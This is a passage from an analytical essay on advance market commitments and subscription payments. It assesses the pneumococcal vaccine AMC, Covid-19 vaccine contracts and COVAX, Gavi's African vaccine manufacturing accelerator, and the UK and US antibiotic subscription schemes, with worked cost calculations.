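These comparisons probably give the AMC too much credit. Donors chose this target because the disease took a heavy toll and vaccines were nearly finished, and both facts would have helped the vaccine spread without an AMC. WHO recommended it in 2007, and advocates had spent years preparing governments for it. Dalberg acknowledges this bias, and adds that its method cannot separate the AMC's effect from that of the rest of Gavi's pneumococcal programme.

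Rotavirus vaccine is also a poor comparison because it was in even shorter supply. Kremer and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the AMC led companies to expand faster. But people who advised governments told Dalberg that some countries had asked for both vaccines and took the pneumococcal one because they could not get the rotavirus one. The shortage would then have slowed the rollout of the rotavirus vaccine and sped up that of the pneumococcal vaccine, and the comparison attributes both effects to the AMC.

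*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Reinstein, 2023) brings together three expert reviews of the calculation, written for the Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. Joel Tan tried other vaccines as the comparison and found that their coverage was lower than that of rotavirus vaccine, so the result did not depend on an unusually slow comparator. However, donors had picked the pneumococcal vaccine as a promising target, which is an important difference from every vaccine he could have chosen. Tan also thought the figure of 12 million DALYs might be too high, because it relies on an old estimate of the disease's toll, which had been falling for two decades before the AMC. Dan Tortorice asked for more comparisons. David Manheim strongly favoured AMCs for global health but thought them less useful for new diseases and distant targets.

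In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Advance Market Commitments"*, Kremer, Snyder and Levin (2023) agreed that readers should treat the estimate with caution. They pointed out that it could also be too low, because it takes the date the vaccine became available as given and so leaves out any effect the commitment had on the vaccine's development. That effect was probably small for the first two vaccines, which were already in late trials.

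In interviews in seven countries, most of the officials who decided to introduce the vaccine had never heard of the AMC. They cited the number of children dying, encouragement from Gavi and WHO, and whether doses were available. The AMC could still have influenced them by increasing supply. Its influence is clearer in Indonesia, which had been paying nearly $20 a dose and had put off a national programme. The chance to buy at $2.90 before the pilot closed was central to its decision to go ahead. The AMC probably did bring vaccination forward, but 67 million is better read as a generous estimate than a central one.

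### Little effect on research, more on packaging

The pilot's first official objective was to speed up the development of suitable vaccines. In the second evaluation, Gavi reports no evidence that the pilot accelerated research on products in development. All five manufacturers that Dalberg asked said it had made no real difference to their research. The 2015 evaluation had reached much the same conclusion.

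The Serum Institute's vaccine is the only possible exception. The company received both push and pull funding, because it also had a Gates Foundation grant that required it to supply poor countries at an agreed price. Its clinical trials still took eight or nine years, and it blamed the difficulty of the product and regulators at home. A Korean company, SK Chemicals, gave up after losing a patent case to Pfizer. A promise to buy the finished vaccine could not remove these obstacles. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, likewise find that AMCs are promising but need other measures alongside them.

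This is weak evidence against using AMCs for research, because most of the research was already finished. The Gavi countries also made up only about a tenth of the world market by value, so a company developing a pneumococcal vaccine could expect to earn more in other countries.

The AMC had a clearer effect on packaging. GSK and Pfizer both developed four-dose vials, which cost less per dose and take up less room in a refrigerator. The change required a preservative, new tests and new regulatory approval. One of the companies told Dalberg that it did not think it would have made this investment without the AMC. Developing the vials was a small technical step for a known customer, much more like building a factory than discovering a vaccine.

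### The case that donors paid too much

MSF accepts that the AMC increased supply, but argues that it enriched two large companies. Pfizer and GSK received $1.24 billion in top-ups, which was 82% of the money donors had pledged and about two and a half times what the companies said they had invested in capacity. MSF says the donors set the $3.50 cap without seeing the companies' costs and with too little industry expertise. It also says a lower cap might still have attracted the companies.

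MSF also points out that prices fell by only about 15% in a decade. The pneumococcal vaccine remained one of the most expensive that Gavi supports, which worries countries that will eventually have to pay the full price themselves. Pakistan introduced it in 2012 without setting aside enough money and paid its share late every year through 2015. Late payment was rare by 2019, when only 2% of countries with a share to pay were behind.

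The second evaluation also found that the pilot did little to make companies compete on price. For nearly ten years there were only two suppliers, and neither could gain a larger share of the subsidy by cutting its price. Within about a year of the Serum Institute offering its vaccine at $2, Kenya and Kyrgyzstan had asked to switch to it.

Defenders of the price often compare it with what others pay. Kremer and colleagues report that lower-income countries in the Americas paid $12 or more a dose, and the US government $137. Gavi therefore got a large discount, but the comparison is little evidence of whether it could have got a larger one, because the same companies set those prices for customers who had more money and no other supplier.

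### Why offering too little can cost more

Kremer and colleagues have a better reply, based on the companies' reservation prices. These can be well above the cost of making a dose, because a company also has to recover the cost of its plant and may fear that richer countries will demand a discount when they see what Gavi pays. Since the donor does not know the reservation price, it may offer too much and waste some money, or offer too little and leave children without the vaccine.

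They compare the $3.50 price with an alternative of $2. Take 1,000 doses, which prevent the loss of 63 DALYs. The lower price saves the donor $1,500, and if other health programmes cost $1,638 per DALY, that money prevents the loss of another 0.9. If the companies refuse, the donor loses the 63 DALYs but keeps the $3,550 that the doses would have cost it, including the top-up and delivery. Spent elsewhere, this buys back about 2.2, so the net loss is roughly 61. The lower price is therefore worth trying only if the chance of refusal is below

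*0.9 ÷ 61 = 1.5%*

In the main text, Kremer and colleagues say that a 4% risk of refusal would be enough to justify paying $3.50, but their appendix gives 1.5% for what appears to be the same case. The threshold would be 4% if other programmes cost about $650 per DALY. As the table shows, it depends heavily on the assumed cost of those programmes. The first three rows come from the appendix, and the last applies the same formula to the vaccine's own cost per DALY.

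| What the saved money would cost per DALY elsewhere | Risk of refusal above which $3.50 is the better offer |
|---|---|
| $1,638 | 1.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25.4% |
| $83 | about 89% |

A donor with very good alternative uses for its money should therefore bargain much harder than one without them. Gavi buys other vaccines and might have had such uses, so the lower rows deserve more attention than the 4% in the text.

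The calculation also assumes that a refusal is final. In practice, a donor whose $2 offer was refused could then offer $3.50. If the delay lost the programme a fifth of its doses, the threshold in the first row would rise from 1.5% to about 7%. That is still low, and companies would learn to wait if a donor were known to raise its offers. But a low first offer looks less reckless with this threshold than with the original one.

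Kremer and colleagues assume that the two companies accept or refuse together. They concede elsewhere that at least one would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both stayed in the program when the price fell to $2.90, although one probably had much higher costs. With only one company, donors might have paid less per dose, but they would have started with a smaller supply and no second source if a factory failed. The Serum Institute's $2 price also does not settle whether donors could have paid less at the start, because it came ten years later from a company with a cheaper process and a grant.

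MSF is probably right that the donors could have paid somewhat less, and its demand to see the companies' costs is reasonable. But donors in 2009 could not have known how much less they could pay without losing a supplier, and the early shortages suggest that such a loss would have been very harmful.

The same reasoning applies to the 20 cents a dose that donors asked the poorest countries to pay. Kremer and colleagues find that even if other programmes could avert a DALY for only $150, dropping this charge would have been worthwhile if it had raised the number of children vaccinated by 4.8%. Full participation by India would have raised it by about 53%, so a 9% chance of bringing India in would have justified free doses for everyone. It is less clear that free doses would have had this effect, because several of Dalberg's interviewees said that countries paying so little hardly considered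 the price.

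## Covid-19 vaccines: buying from several named developers before approval

For the pneumococcal commitment, donors took more than three years to get from a list of possible vaccines to signed agreements. The US government signed contracts for six Covid-19 vaccines between March and August 2020. Through Operation Warp Speed, it chose the companies itself and sought 300 million doses, the first of them by January 2021. The table lists the main commitments as of August 2020.

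| Developer | Most the government would pay | Doses ordered | What the money was for | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | $1.95 billion | 100 million | Doses of an authorised vaccine | December 2020 |
| Moderna | $2.48 billion | 100 million | $955 million for development, the rest for doses | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1.46 billion | 100 million | $456 million for development, the rest for doses | February 2021 |
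| Novavax | $1.6 billion | 100 million | Trials, manufacturing and doses together | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca, with Oxford University | $1.2 billion | 300 million | Trials, manufacturing and doses together | None |
| Sanofi, with GSK | $2.1 billion | 100 million | Trials, manufacturing and doses together | None |

Kremer and colleagues describe these contracts as having "widely varying forms". Pfizer's contract was pull funding with a named supplier. The government owed Pfizer $19.50 a dose only if regulators licensed the vaccine or authorised it for emergency use. Pfizer paid for its own trials and factories, but its German partner BioNTech, which had invented the vaccine, received push funding of up to €375 million from the German government.

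The other five contracts mixed push and pull. The government helped to pay for trials and production lines, and companies began making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose most of that money. Moderna's contract also had a pull element, because part of the price was a bonus for delivering on time.

AstraZeneca's and Sanofi's contracts, worth up to $3.3 billion together, never produced a vaccine authorised in the United States, although other countries used AstraZeneca's widely. Pfizer's contract would have cost the government nothing if its vaccine had not been authorised, but those terms might not have worked for every developer. Pfizer was one of the world's largest drug companies and could absorb the loss if its vaccine failed. Moderna and Novavax had never brought a product to market, and neither could easily have financed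 a 30,000-volunteer trial and a supply chain with only a conditional order.

### Why the government picked the companies

An open offer makes most sense when the funder cannot tell who is likely to succeed. In the spring of 2020 the government knew a fair amount about the vaccine candidates because its own scientists had worked on some of them, and it could follow early trial results as they arrived. Clancy and colleagues advise contracting directly with firms that can be identified in advance. That advice applies here, except that the government could identify only a promising group, not a single winner.

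The US government reduced its risk by backing six vaccines that used three technologies, two vaccines for each. Moderna and Pfizer used messenger RNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson put similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and Novavax and Sanofi used the protein itself. If one technology had failed, four candidates would have remained.

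Timing was the stronger reason for choosing direct contracts. A company normally waits for trial results before it builds a production line, because most candidates fail. In 2020, waiting would have meant months more of deaths and closed businesses after a vaccine had been shown to work. A company paid only for success would have had to raise the money to build early and risk losing it. Sayed and Snyder's model also suggests that a reward large enough to attract companies with little chance of success would have overpaid those most likely to succeed.

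Shortages of inputs gave the government another reason to coordinate. Every developer needed vials, filters, specialised bags for growing cells and people who knew how to run the equipment. A bigger reward cannot quickly increase the supply of these, and with dozens of companies competing for them, each could have ended up missing something it needed. The government used the Defense Production Act, which lets it move its own orders to the front of a supplier's queue, to help companies it was funding. Pfizer did not at first have the same priority. It cut its worldwide production target for 2020 from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because it had trouble obtaining materials. The government agreed to help with supplies when Pfizer sold it a further 100 million doses that December.

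Paying for factories also carried a risk. The government had reserved capacity at a Baltimore plant run by the contractor Emergent BioSolutions in a $628 million deal. In early 2021, workers there contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses. A contract that paid only for usable doses would have left that loss with the supplier.

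### What early capacity was worth

Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, concluded that when speed matters most, a government buying vaccines should pay for manufacturing capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure, while keeping some reward for speed. Two of the colleagues, Kremer and Snyder, had advised Gavi and the World Bank on paying for Covid-19 vaccines.

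Their conclusion, which may seem odd coming from leading advocates of pull funding, follows from the way a company earns money on a fixed order. For example, an order for 600 million doses at $20 each pays the company $12 billion, whether a plant that makes 50 million doses a month fills it in a year or a plant twice the size fills it in six months. With the larger plant, the money arrives three months sooner on average, which is worth a little under $300 million at a 10% discount rate. If the extra capacity costs $500 million, the company won't build it, however much the public would gain from finishing six months earlier. A higher price per dose hardly changes this, for the same reason that a plain subsidy adds no capacity in the pneumococcal model.

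In *Science* in early 2021, many of the same economists estimated that capacity to make 3 billion courses of vaccine a year would bring the world benefits of $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 a course. Buyers were then paying between $6 and $40 a course. They estimated that capacity for another billion courses a year would allow widespread vaccination to finish more than four months sooner and add benefits of $576 to $989 a course. The extra capacity is worth less per course because the first doses go to the people most at risk.

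These estimates count lives and economic output, and they depend on how long the pandemic would have kept doing damage and how well vaccines would stop it. Variants that partly escaped the vaccines, and people who refused them, would lower the figures. But even if the lowest estimate for the extra capacity were ten times too high, a course would still be worth more than the top price.

The same reasoning favours backing more candidates than seems prudent. Another candidate is useful only if it works and all the others fail, so each one adds less than the last. If every candidate independently has a chance *p* of success, having a vaccine is worth *V*, and backing a candidate costs *C*, a government should keep adding candidates as long as

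*p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) × V > C*

where *n* counts the candidates including the new one. Suppose that *p* is 0.2, *V* is $500 billion and *C* is $2 billion. Six candidates give a 74% chance of at least one vaccine. A seventh raises the chance by about five percentage points, which is worth $26 billion. The government should go on to 18 candidates, when the chance reaches 98%, even though it would expect more than 14 of them to fail.

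Candidates' chances of success are not independent, however, so the choice of candidates matters as well as the number. Suppose each technology has a 50% chance of working at all, and that if it does, each candidate using it has a 40% chance. Each candidate still has a 20% chance overall. Six candidates that share one technology give a 48% chance of at least one vaccine, while two candidates in each of three technologies give 69%. By this reasoning, Operation Warp Speed spread its money sensibly across technologies but probably backed too few candidates. The best argument against a much longer list is the limited supply of inputs, because adding a production line does not help if it takes filters from another line.

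The calculation also gives no value to any working vaccine after the first. In practice a second and third added supply, and four of the six candidates the United States chose eventually won authorisation. A government that had expected this success rate would have spent more on capacity for each vaccine and less on extra candidates.

### COVAX and the countries that ordered late

Gavi launched the COVAX AMC in June 2020 to buy vaccines for 92 poorer countries. It was the donor-funded part of COVAX, which richer countries could also use to buy vaccines. Kremer and colleagues describe a $2 billion fund that would guarantee manufacturers a volume of sales before their vaccines were approved. On the day of the launch, AstraZeneca agreed to supply 300 million doses in a $750 million deal with Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which finances vaccine research.

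Gavi had raised about $2.4 billion by the end of 2020, enough to meet its first target but much less than it needed. Pledges reached $9.6 billion only in June 2021. Some of the money, $975 million according to Gavi's *Board papers* (2026), came from bonds backed by donors' promises of future aid.

By then, governments had already reserved much of the early supply. According to a count in the *BMJ*, they had ordered almost 7.5 billion doses by mid-November 2020, just over half of them for high-income countries with 14% of the world's population. Many of those countries had ordered several times what they needed in case some vaccines failed, the same reason the United States backed six candidates. But the orders did not by themselves increase the supply that winter, so earlier deliveries to one country meant later deliveries to others.

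COVAX also depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. In March 2021, as infections surged at home, India stopped large exports and did not resume them until November. By mid-May COVAX had shipped about 65 million doses, instead of the planned 170 million or more. The European Union had also begun to require permission for vaccine exports in January. Gavi had contracts with suppliers but not with their governments, which could keep the vaccines in the country.

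COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth in mid-January 2022, and many of those were surplus doses donated by rich countries. Some arrived so close to expiry that health services struggled to use them. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses, and modellers estimated that it had prevented 2.7 million deaths in the 92 countries. That is a large achievement, but the doses would have saved more lives if they had arrived on schedule.

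It is hard to say how much of the delay came from late funding. Gavi's Board later acknowledged, in a statement carried by DevelopmentAid, that the time taken to raise money had slowed the response and contributed to unequal access. Earlier money would have bought a better place in the queue and perhaps a wider choice of suppliers, but it would not have stopped India from restricting vaccine exports. Only unreserved manufacturing capacity would have helped poor countries without taking doses from someone else, and it had to be paid for in 2020.

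Critics accurately call the COVAX AMC a set of advance purchase agreements. Gavi negotiated different prices and terms with each supplier and paid some of them in advance, rather than publishing a price and a specification that any manufacturer could meet. Companies outside those talks had no purchase commitment to rely on, and no equivalent of the pneumococcal AMC's tail price bound all suppliers afterwards. Kremer and colleagues themselves word their description carefully, writing that COVAX contained a component "explicitly labeled an AMC".

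The terms of Gavi's purchase were a bigger problem than the label. Gavi and the US government had the same good reasons to deal with named suppliers in a pandemic. But by paying in advance, Gavi took on risks that an AMC would have left with the manufacturer. It paid Novavax about $700 million towards doses that Novavax never delivered under the agreement. After a legal dispute, Novavax agreed in 2024 to settle for up to $475 million in payments and credits to Gavi, spread over several years.

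Gavi responded to the slow fundraising mainly by setting aside $500 million for the start of the next emergency, in its First Response Fund. It drew on this fund in November 2026, during an outbreak of the Bundibugyo species of Ebola virus. According to allAfrica's *Gavi Signs Agreement With Serum Institute of India to Secure Rapid Access* (2026), Gavi promised to buy up to 1.5 million doses of a vaccine that the Serum Institute was developing with Oxford University. Supply depends on trial results, regulatory approval and a recommendation to use the vaccine. Gavi was again buying in advance from one named company, but this time it had the money before the outbreak began.

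### Paying for vaccines made in Africa

The export bans persuaded African governments that they needed factories of their own. Africa has about a fifth of the world's people but makes roughly 0.1% of the world's vaccines. The African Union wants the continent to produce 60% of the doses it uses by 2040. In June 2024 Gavi launched the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, a ten-year fund of up to $1 billion. Later pledges raised it to about $1.2 billion.

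The accelerator is much closer to a true AMC than COVAX was. Any manufacturer that makes an eligible vaccine in Africa can collect, and Gavi pays only for results, in two ways. One payment is a fixed sum, in effect a prize, for winning WHO prequalification, the quality approval a manufacturer needs before it can sell to UNICEF. The other is a top-up on each dose the manufacturer delivers after winning a UNICEF tender. The rates below come from Gavi's *AVMA+ Addendum to Key Terms* (2026).

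| What the manufacturer does in Africa | Payment on prequalification | Top-up per dose |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the active ingredient using messenger RNA or a viral vector | $25 million | $0.50 |
| Makes the active ingredient of another priority vaccine, such as cholera or malaria | $20 million | $0.50 |
| Makes the active ingredient of any other vaccine Gavi supports | None | $0.40 |
| Only fills the vials, for a priority vaccine | $10 million | $0.30, up to $1 a vial |
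| Only fills the vials, for any other vaccine Gavi supports | None | $0.30, up to $1 a vial |

To collect the higher rates, a company must also fill the vials in Africa. No manufacturer can receive more than $250 million in all, or more than $50 million for filling alone. Gavi also limits spending on any one disease to $300 million, so that a single popular vaccine doesn't use up the fund. According to its *What is the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator (AVMA)?*, Gavi wants at least four African manufacturers to win a UNICEF tender and at least 800 million doses to be bought with the accelerator's support by 2035.

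Gavi's *African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator (AVMA)* (2025) reported 18 expressions of interest against a first-year target of five, and 13 agreements to transfer technology to African companies. But an expression of interest costs a company very little. The paper forecast that only three manufacturers would win prequalification within five years, fewer than the four that Gavi wants to see winning tenders.

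No manufacturer had received any money by July 2026, two years after the launch. Gavi then considered eight products to be on a credible path to prequalification and expected to make its first payment late in the year. It does not appear to have announced a payment by early December. Flory (2026), in *Development and Innovative Finance Update*, attributes the delay to regulatory constraints and technical setbacks. The pull fund has not lost any money through the delay, and two years is a short time to build a vaccine plant and get it approved. The more serious doubt is whether the payments are large enough.

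The pneumococcal contract fixed the early price at $7 a dose. The accelerator fixes only the top-up, and the rest of the price depends on competition in UNICEF's tenders. If an African plant needs $2 a dose to survive and an established rival sells at $1.60, a top-up of 50 cents lets the plant bid $1.50 and win. If the rival drops its price to $1.30, the top-up is no longer enough. Similar pressure on prices has already begun, because Gavi raised less than it had hoped for 2026 to 2030. It plans to buy fewer doses of some vaccines and is pressing for lower prices, while trying to support the new suppliers from a separate budget. Flory warns that even with the subsidy, new companies may not win enough business to reach an efficient scale.

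In July 2026 Gavi's Board approved another $189 million. allAfrica's *Gavi Doubles Down On Global Immunization Drive, Targets 500 Million More Children* reports that $139 million of this will buy African-made vaccines and $50 million will go to health agencies, including Africa's new medicines regulator. Gavi's proposal mentioned buying up to 70 million doses (Gavi, 2026). The new money should help with demand, because Gavi will use it to pay its whole share of the price instead of drawing on a country's ordinary vaccine budget. Part of the $139 million will probably buy doses that Gavi needed anyway, because Gavi's financial forecast includes it as money towards a shortfall in country vaccine budgets, although Flory presents every dollar as additional to Gavi's main programme. The Board is due to consider higher top-ups on 9 and 10 December 2026, a year before the first scheduled review.

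The South African company Biovac is testing a cholera vaccine that it hopes to produce from start to finish in Cape Town by late 2028, and it expects its first safety and efficacy results by June 2027, according to Imray (2026), in *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production*. Biovac plans to make 30 to 40 million doses a year. If it wins prequalification and sells them all through UNICEF, it will collect $20 million at once and then $15 million to $20 million a year. That income is useful, but none of it arrives before the new factory is running, so Biovac has borrowed €75 million from the European Investment Bank to help build it. Gavi has recognised this difficulty and is working with MedAccess, a British finance company, on ways for manufacturers to get money in advance.

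## Antibiotics: a prize for a test and subscriptions for drugs

Gavi's African accelerator pays a manufacturer more for every extra dose it sells. That suits vaccines, because each additional child vaccinated benefits. It would be a bad way to pay for a new antibiotic, because frequent use makes bacteria resistant sooner. Doctors therefore try to keep a new antibiotic for patients whose infections older drugs can't cure, which reduces the company's sales.

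In September 2026 Merck said it would stop making and selling Recarbrio, an antibiotic for resistant infections, in the United States, where regulators had approved it in 2019. The company cited a review of its products. Two experts explain the failure differently in *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. Henry Skinner, who runs a fund that invests in antibiotic developers, says drugs held in reserve will "sit on the shelf for long periods and generate little revenue". Brad Spellberg, a hospital medical director, says Recarbrio was hardly different from several competitors and "was never going to be used".

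If Skinner is right, somebody should pay to keep such drugs available, and if Spellberg is right, the market worked as it should. Both may be partly right about Recarbrio. But several small companies have gone bankrupt even after winning approval for a new antibiotic, which suggests that poor drugs are not the whole problem.

### What a fixed fee changes

Suppose a new antibiotic is the only effective drug for 1,000 patients a year, while another 19,000 have infections that older drugs would cure. A course costs £200 to make and sells for £2,000. The company also spends £5 million a year on its production line, safety monitoring and further studies, no matter how many courses it sells. The table compares payment per course with a fixed fee of £10 million a year.

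| | Only the 1,000 patients who need it | All 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, paid per course | £2 million | £40 million |
| Profit or loss, paid per course | £3.2 million loss | £31 million profit |
| Revenue, fixed fee | £10 million | £10 million |
| Profit, fixed fee | £4.8 million | £1 million |

A company paid per course loses money if doctors use the drug carefully and makes a good profit if they give it to everyone. A fixed fee brings in the same revenue either way. It also gives the company a small reason to prefer careful use, which saves the cost of making the other 19,000 courses.

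A higher price would not solve the problem. At £5,200 a course the company would break even on 1,000 patients, but it would gain £5,000 from every further patient, which would give it more reason to promote the drug. Some hospitals might also hesitate to stock it for the patients who need it.

But if resistance spread and 5,000 patients needed the drug, the company would have to spend another £800,000 on making it and the fee would not rise, so it might prefer to let stocks run out. A subscription contract therefore has to require the company to supply the drug.

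### The British subscription

The British government said in 2019 that it would test this kind of payment. NICE's *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK* describes the pilot, which covered two drugs, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime with avibactam. NICE, the agency that assesses whether medicines are worth their cost, estimated what each drug was worth to the health service. NHS England, which runs the service in England, then negotiated with the companies. In July 2022 it became the first health system to award contracts that paid for antibiotics regardless of how much was used.

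NHS England capped the fee at £10 million a year for each drug, for up to ten years (Remap Consulting, 2022). The Pharmaceutical Journal's *First two antimicrobial drugs funded by NHS subscription payment scheme* reported that about 1,700 patients a year would be eligible for the two drugs. At the maximum fee for both, the NHS would pay almost £12,000 per eligible patient. This is a lot for a course of antibiotics, but the fee also paid to keep the drugs available in case many more patients needed them.

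NICE and NHS England replaced the full valuation with a points system for the current scheme, which covers all four nations of the UK. A panel of experts scores each drug on 17 criteria in three groups: effectiveness and unmet need, pharmacological benefit, and benefit to the health system. Activity against the bacteria that WHO considers most important counts for 12.2% of the total, and stability in storage for 2.7%, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Everything you need to know about the NHS antibiotic subscription model*. The score determines the fee, as NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* sets out.

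| Share of the maximum score | NHS England's description | Yearly fee in England |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Breakthrough | £20 million |
| 70% to 79% | Critical | £15 million |
| 60% to 69% | Priority | £10 million |
| 50% to 59% | Important | £5 million |
| Below 50% | No contract | None |

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own, much smaller fees. Points are quicker to work out than a full valuation, but the fee rises sharply from one band to the next. A drug that scores 70% instead of 69% earns another £5 million a year, or £75 million over the longest possible contract. An ordinary disagreement between experts about the quality of a trial could make that difference.

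In return for the fee, a company must guarantee supply and report on its performance. It can't tie its sales staff's pay to how much of the antibiotic they sell, and it must tell the NHS how it plans to promote the drug. An independent assessor must confirm that its factories meet standards meant to keep antibiotics out of the environment, where they can increase resistance. Part of the fee depends on the company meeting the contract's requirements, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*.

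Hospitals still pay for each pack they order. NHS England wants the price low enough that hospitals don't avoid the drug when a patient needs it, and high enough that they don't use it carelessly. The fixed fee removes the company's reason to oversell, but a hospital that got the drug free would have less reason to limit its use.

### How firm the British promise is

A company can apply for a subscription only if its drug is already on the market or likely to win approval soon, for example within 12 months. By then the company has paid for the research. NHS England reviews the criteria, the points and the fees every year, so a company starting a trial today doesn't know what its drug would earn at launch.

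The first contract lasts three years. NHS England can extend it to a total of up to 15 years, move the drug to a different band, or end the contract if it decides that the drug no longer justifies one. These powers protect the NHS if a better drug comes along, but they also expose the company to hold-up if the NHS later cuts the fee. The scheme falls short of an AMC because NHS England, though it has published how it pays for finished drugs, has not bound itself to pay a given sum for a drug not yet developed.

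The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, made a similar criticism in a 2023 report, according to a summary in The Pharmaceutical Journal. The Office warned that the scheme's unpredictability would deter investment and said the fees in the two lowest bands were too small to stimulate research. It also urged the UK to coordinate with the United States and the European Union.

The new scheme is also late. NHS England's *Provision of antimicrobials to the NHS in England* (2024), the notice that invited bids, gave a starting date of 1 April 2026. A minister later said in a written answer, carried by Parallel Parliament's *Antimicrobials*, that bidders should expect awards in November and contracts from the first quarter of 2027. A government progress report published on 4 December 2026 still put the start in 2027, according to Marshall's *Antimicrobial subscription model to start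 in 2027* (2026). So more than four years after the pilot contracts, no company has received a payment under the larger scheme.

The pilot shows that a health service can write such a contract and that large drug companies will sign it. It provides little evidence about whether the contracts encourage research, since both drugs already existed. Rebecca Glover of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine complained in 2023 that she had seen no robust evaluation and no aims set in advance to judge the pilot against. In February 2025 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, asked the government to consider how it would track the new scheme's results, including any effect on drug development. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by members of Parliament, called the model "world-leading", which is a fair description of its design,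 but nobody has yet shown that the model caused a company to develop an antibiotic.

### The PASTEUR Act

The PASTEUR Act (Pioneering Antimicrobial Subscriptions To End Upsurging Resistance), a bill before the US Congress, would offer much larger payments. It would give the health department $6 billion for subscriptions to new antibiotics and antifungal drugs. The department could spend up to 6.5% of this on monitoring resistance and helping hospitals and clinics use antibiotics carefully.

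The *PASTEUR Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would require a drug to meet an unmet medical need and treat an infection on the government's list of urgent or serious threats, or one that the health secretary adds. The company would have to apply within two years of the drug's approval, so a drug like Recarbrio would be too old to qualify. As in Britain, experts would help to set a points system, and only drugs above a minimum score would get a contract. The company would have to keep the drug on sale, make enough of it, report on resistance, teach doctors how to use it and follow a plan for appropriate use.

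The table compares the two schemes. The values in the last row assume that the company receives each payment at the end of the year and discounts at 10%.

| | England | PASTEUR Act |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | £5 million to £20 million | $75 million to $300 million, less US sales |
| Length | 3 years, with extensions up to 15 | 10 years, or until a generic copy goes on sale |
| If the drug becomes less important | NHS England can cut the fee or end the contract | The contract continues even if the infection leaves the threat list |
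| Value when the contract starts | £12 million to £50 million for 3 years; £38 million to £152 million for 15 | $461 million to $1.84 billion |

Per resident, both the smallest and the largest American payments would be roughly twice their English equivalents. The schemes differ more in how far a company could rely on being paid. At the outset, NHS England promises only three years of a 15-year contract, which provide about a third of its value. The American government could stop paying only if the company withdrew the drug, broke the contract's conditions or neglected a study that regulators required.

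The deduction for sales is meant to keep a company's revenue from depending on how much of the drug it sells. If a company with a contract for $150 million a year sells $20 million of the drug, the government pays $130 million. If it sells $50 million, the government pays $100 million, and the total is still $150 million. The government deducts the previous year's sales, so a company that sells more gains only by getting the money sooner.

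However, the bill is unclear about small contracts. It sets a minimum yearly payment of $75 million but also requires the government to subtract sales from the payment. If the minimum applies after the subtraction, a company with a $75 million contract would keep the whole fee and all its sales revenue, so it would again earn more by selling more. The health department would have to settle this in its regulations.

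### Six years as a bill

Members of Congress first introduced the PASTEUR Act in 2020, and again in 2021 and 2023. The current version was introduced in the House on 4 February 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce and Budget committees. Five senators introduced a Senate version on 24 June, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Bennet Introduce PASTEUR Act to Fight Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026). No earlier version had received a floor vote in either chamber, as CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* reported. Congress had still not passed the bill in August, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to introduce it again.

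A company that planned its finances around the bill in 2020 has now waited six years for the first payment. A company deciding today has good reason to be more sceptical. Suppose its drug is five years from approval and has a 20% chance of success, and the company expects a contract worth $150 million a year for ten years. Discounted at 10%, the payments would be worth $922 million at approval. Multiplying by 0.2 and discounting for another five years gives about $114 million today. If the remaining trials cost $60 million, the company should go ahead, provided the law is already in force. If it thinks Congress has only a 30% chance of passing the bill in time, the offer is worth $34 million and the company should stop. To justify continuing, it would need to put that chance above 52%.

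Reintroducing the bill therefore costs the government nothing, but it also leads to little research. Passing it would remove most of this doubt, because the bill provides the $6 billion immediately and lets the department hold it until it is spent, so future Congresses would not have to vote for the money each year.

The $6 billion would cover two drugs for ten years at the highest rate, or eight at the lowest, not counting inflation, the money for hospitals or any deduction for sales. The bill doesn't reserve anything for later applicants, so a company with a drug in early research would still have to guess whether companies with finished drugs would use up the fund first, much as later manufacturers of pneumococcal vaccine had to.

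### Cost and modest drugs

Six billion dollars is a lot to pay for perhaps two to eight drugs that doctors will try not to use. The sponsors argue in the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *The PASTEUR Act (S.4875)* (2026) that the deduction for sales stops the government from paying more than it needs to. The deduction prevents a company from collecting a large fee on top of large sales, but it saves little on drugs that stay in reserve, which are the drugs the bill is for. Companies would also not have to disclose their research costs when they applied, so the government could overpay without knowing it, as MSF says donors did for the pneumococcal vaccine.

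The benefits give supporters a stronger argument. Drug-resistant infections kill more than 35,000 Americans a year. If preventing a death is worth $1 million, far less than American agencies usually assume, the programme would pay for itself by preventing 6,000 deaths, less than 2% of the 350,000 expected over ten years at the present rate. AMR.Solutions (2026), a newsletter by John Rex, cites a much higher estimate of 9.9 million lives saved and a return of 125 to 1. Rex is chief medical officer of a company that develops antifungal drugs, which the bill would also cover, so he is not neutral. Any such ratio also depends on how many of the drugs would have appeared without the subscription. The $1 million calculation is more persuasive because it holds even if most of them would have appeared anyway.

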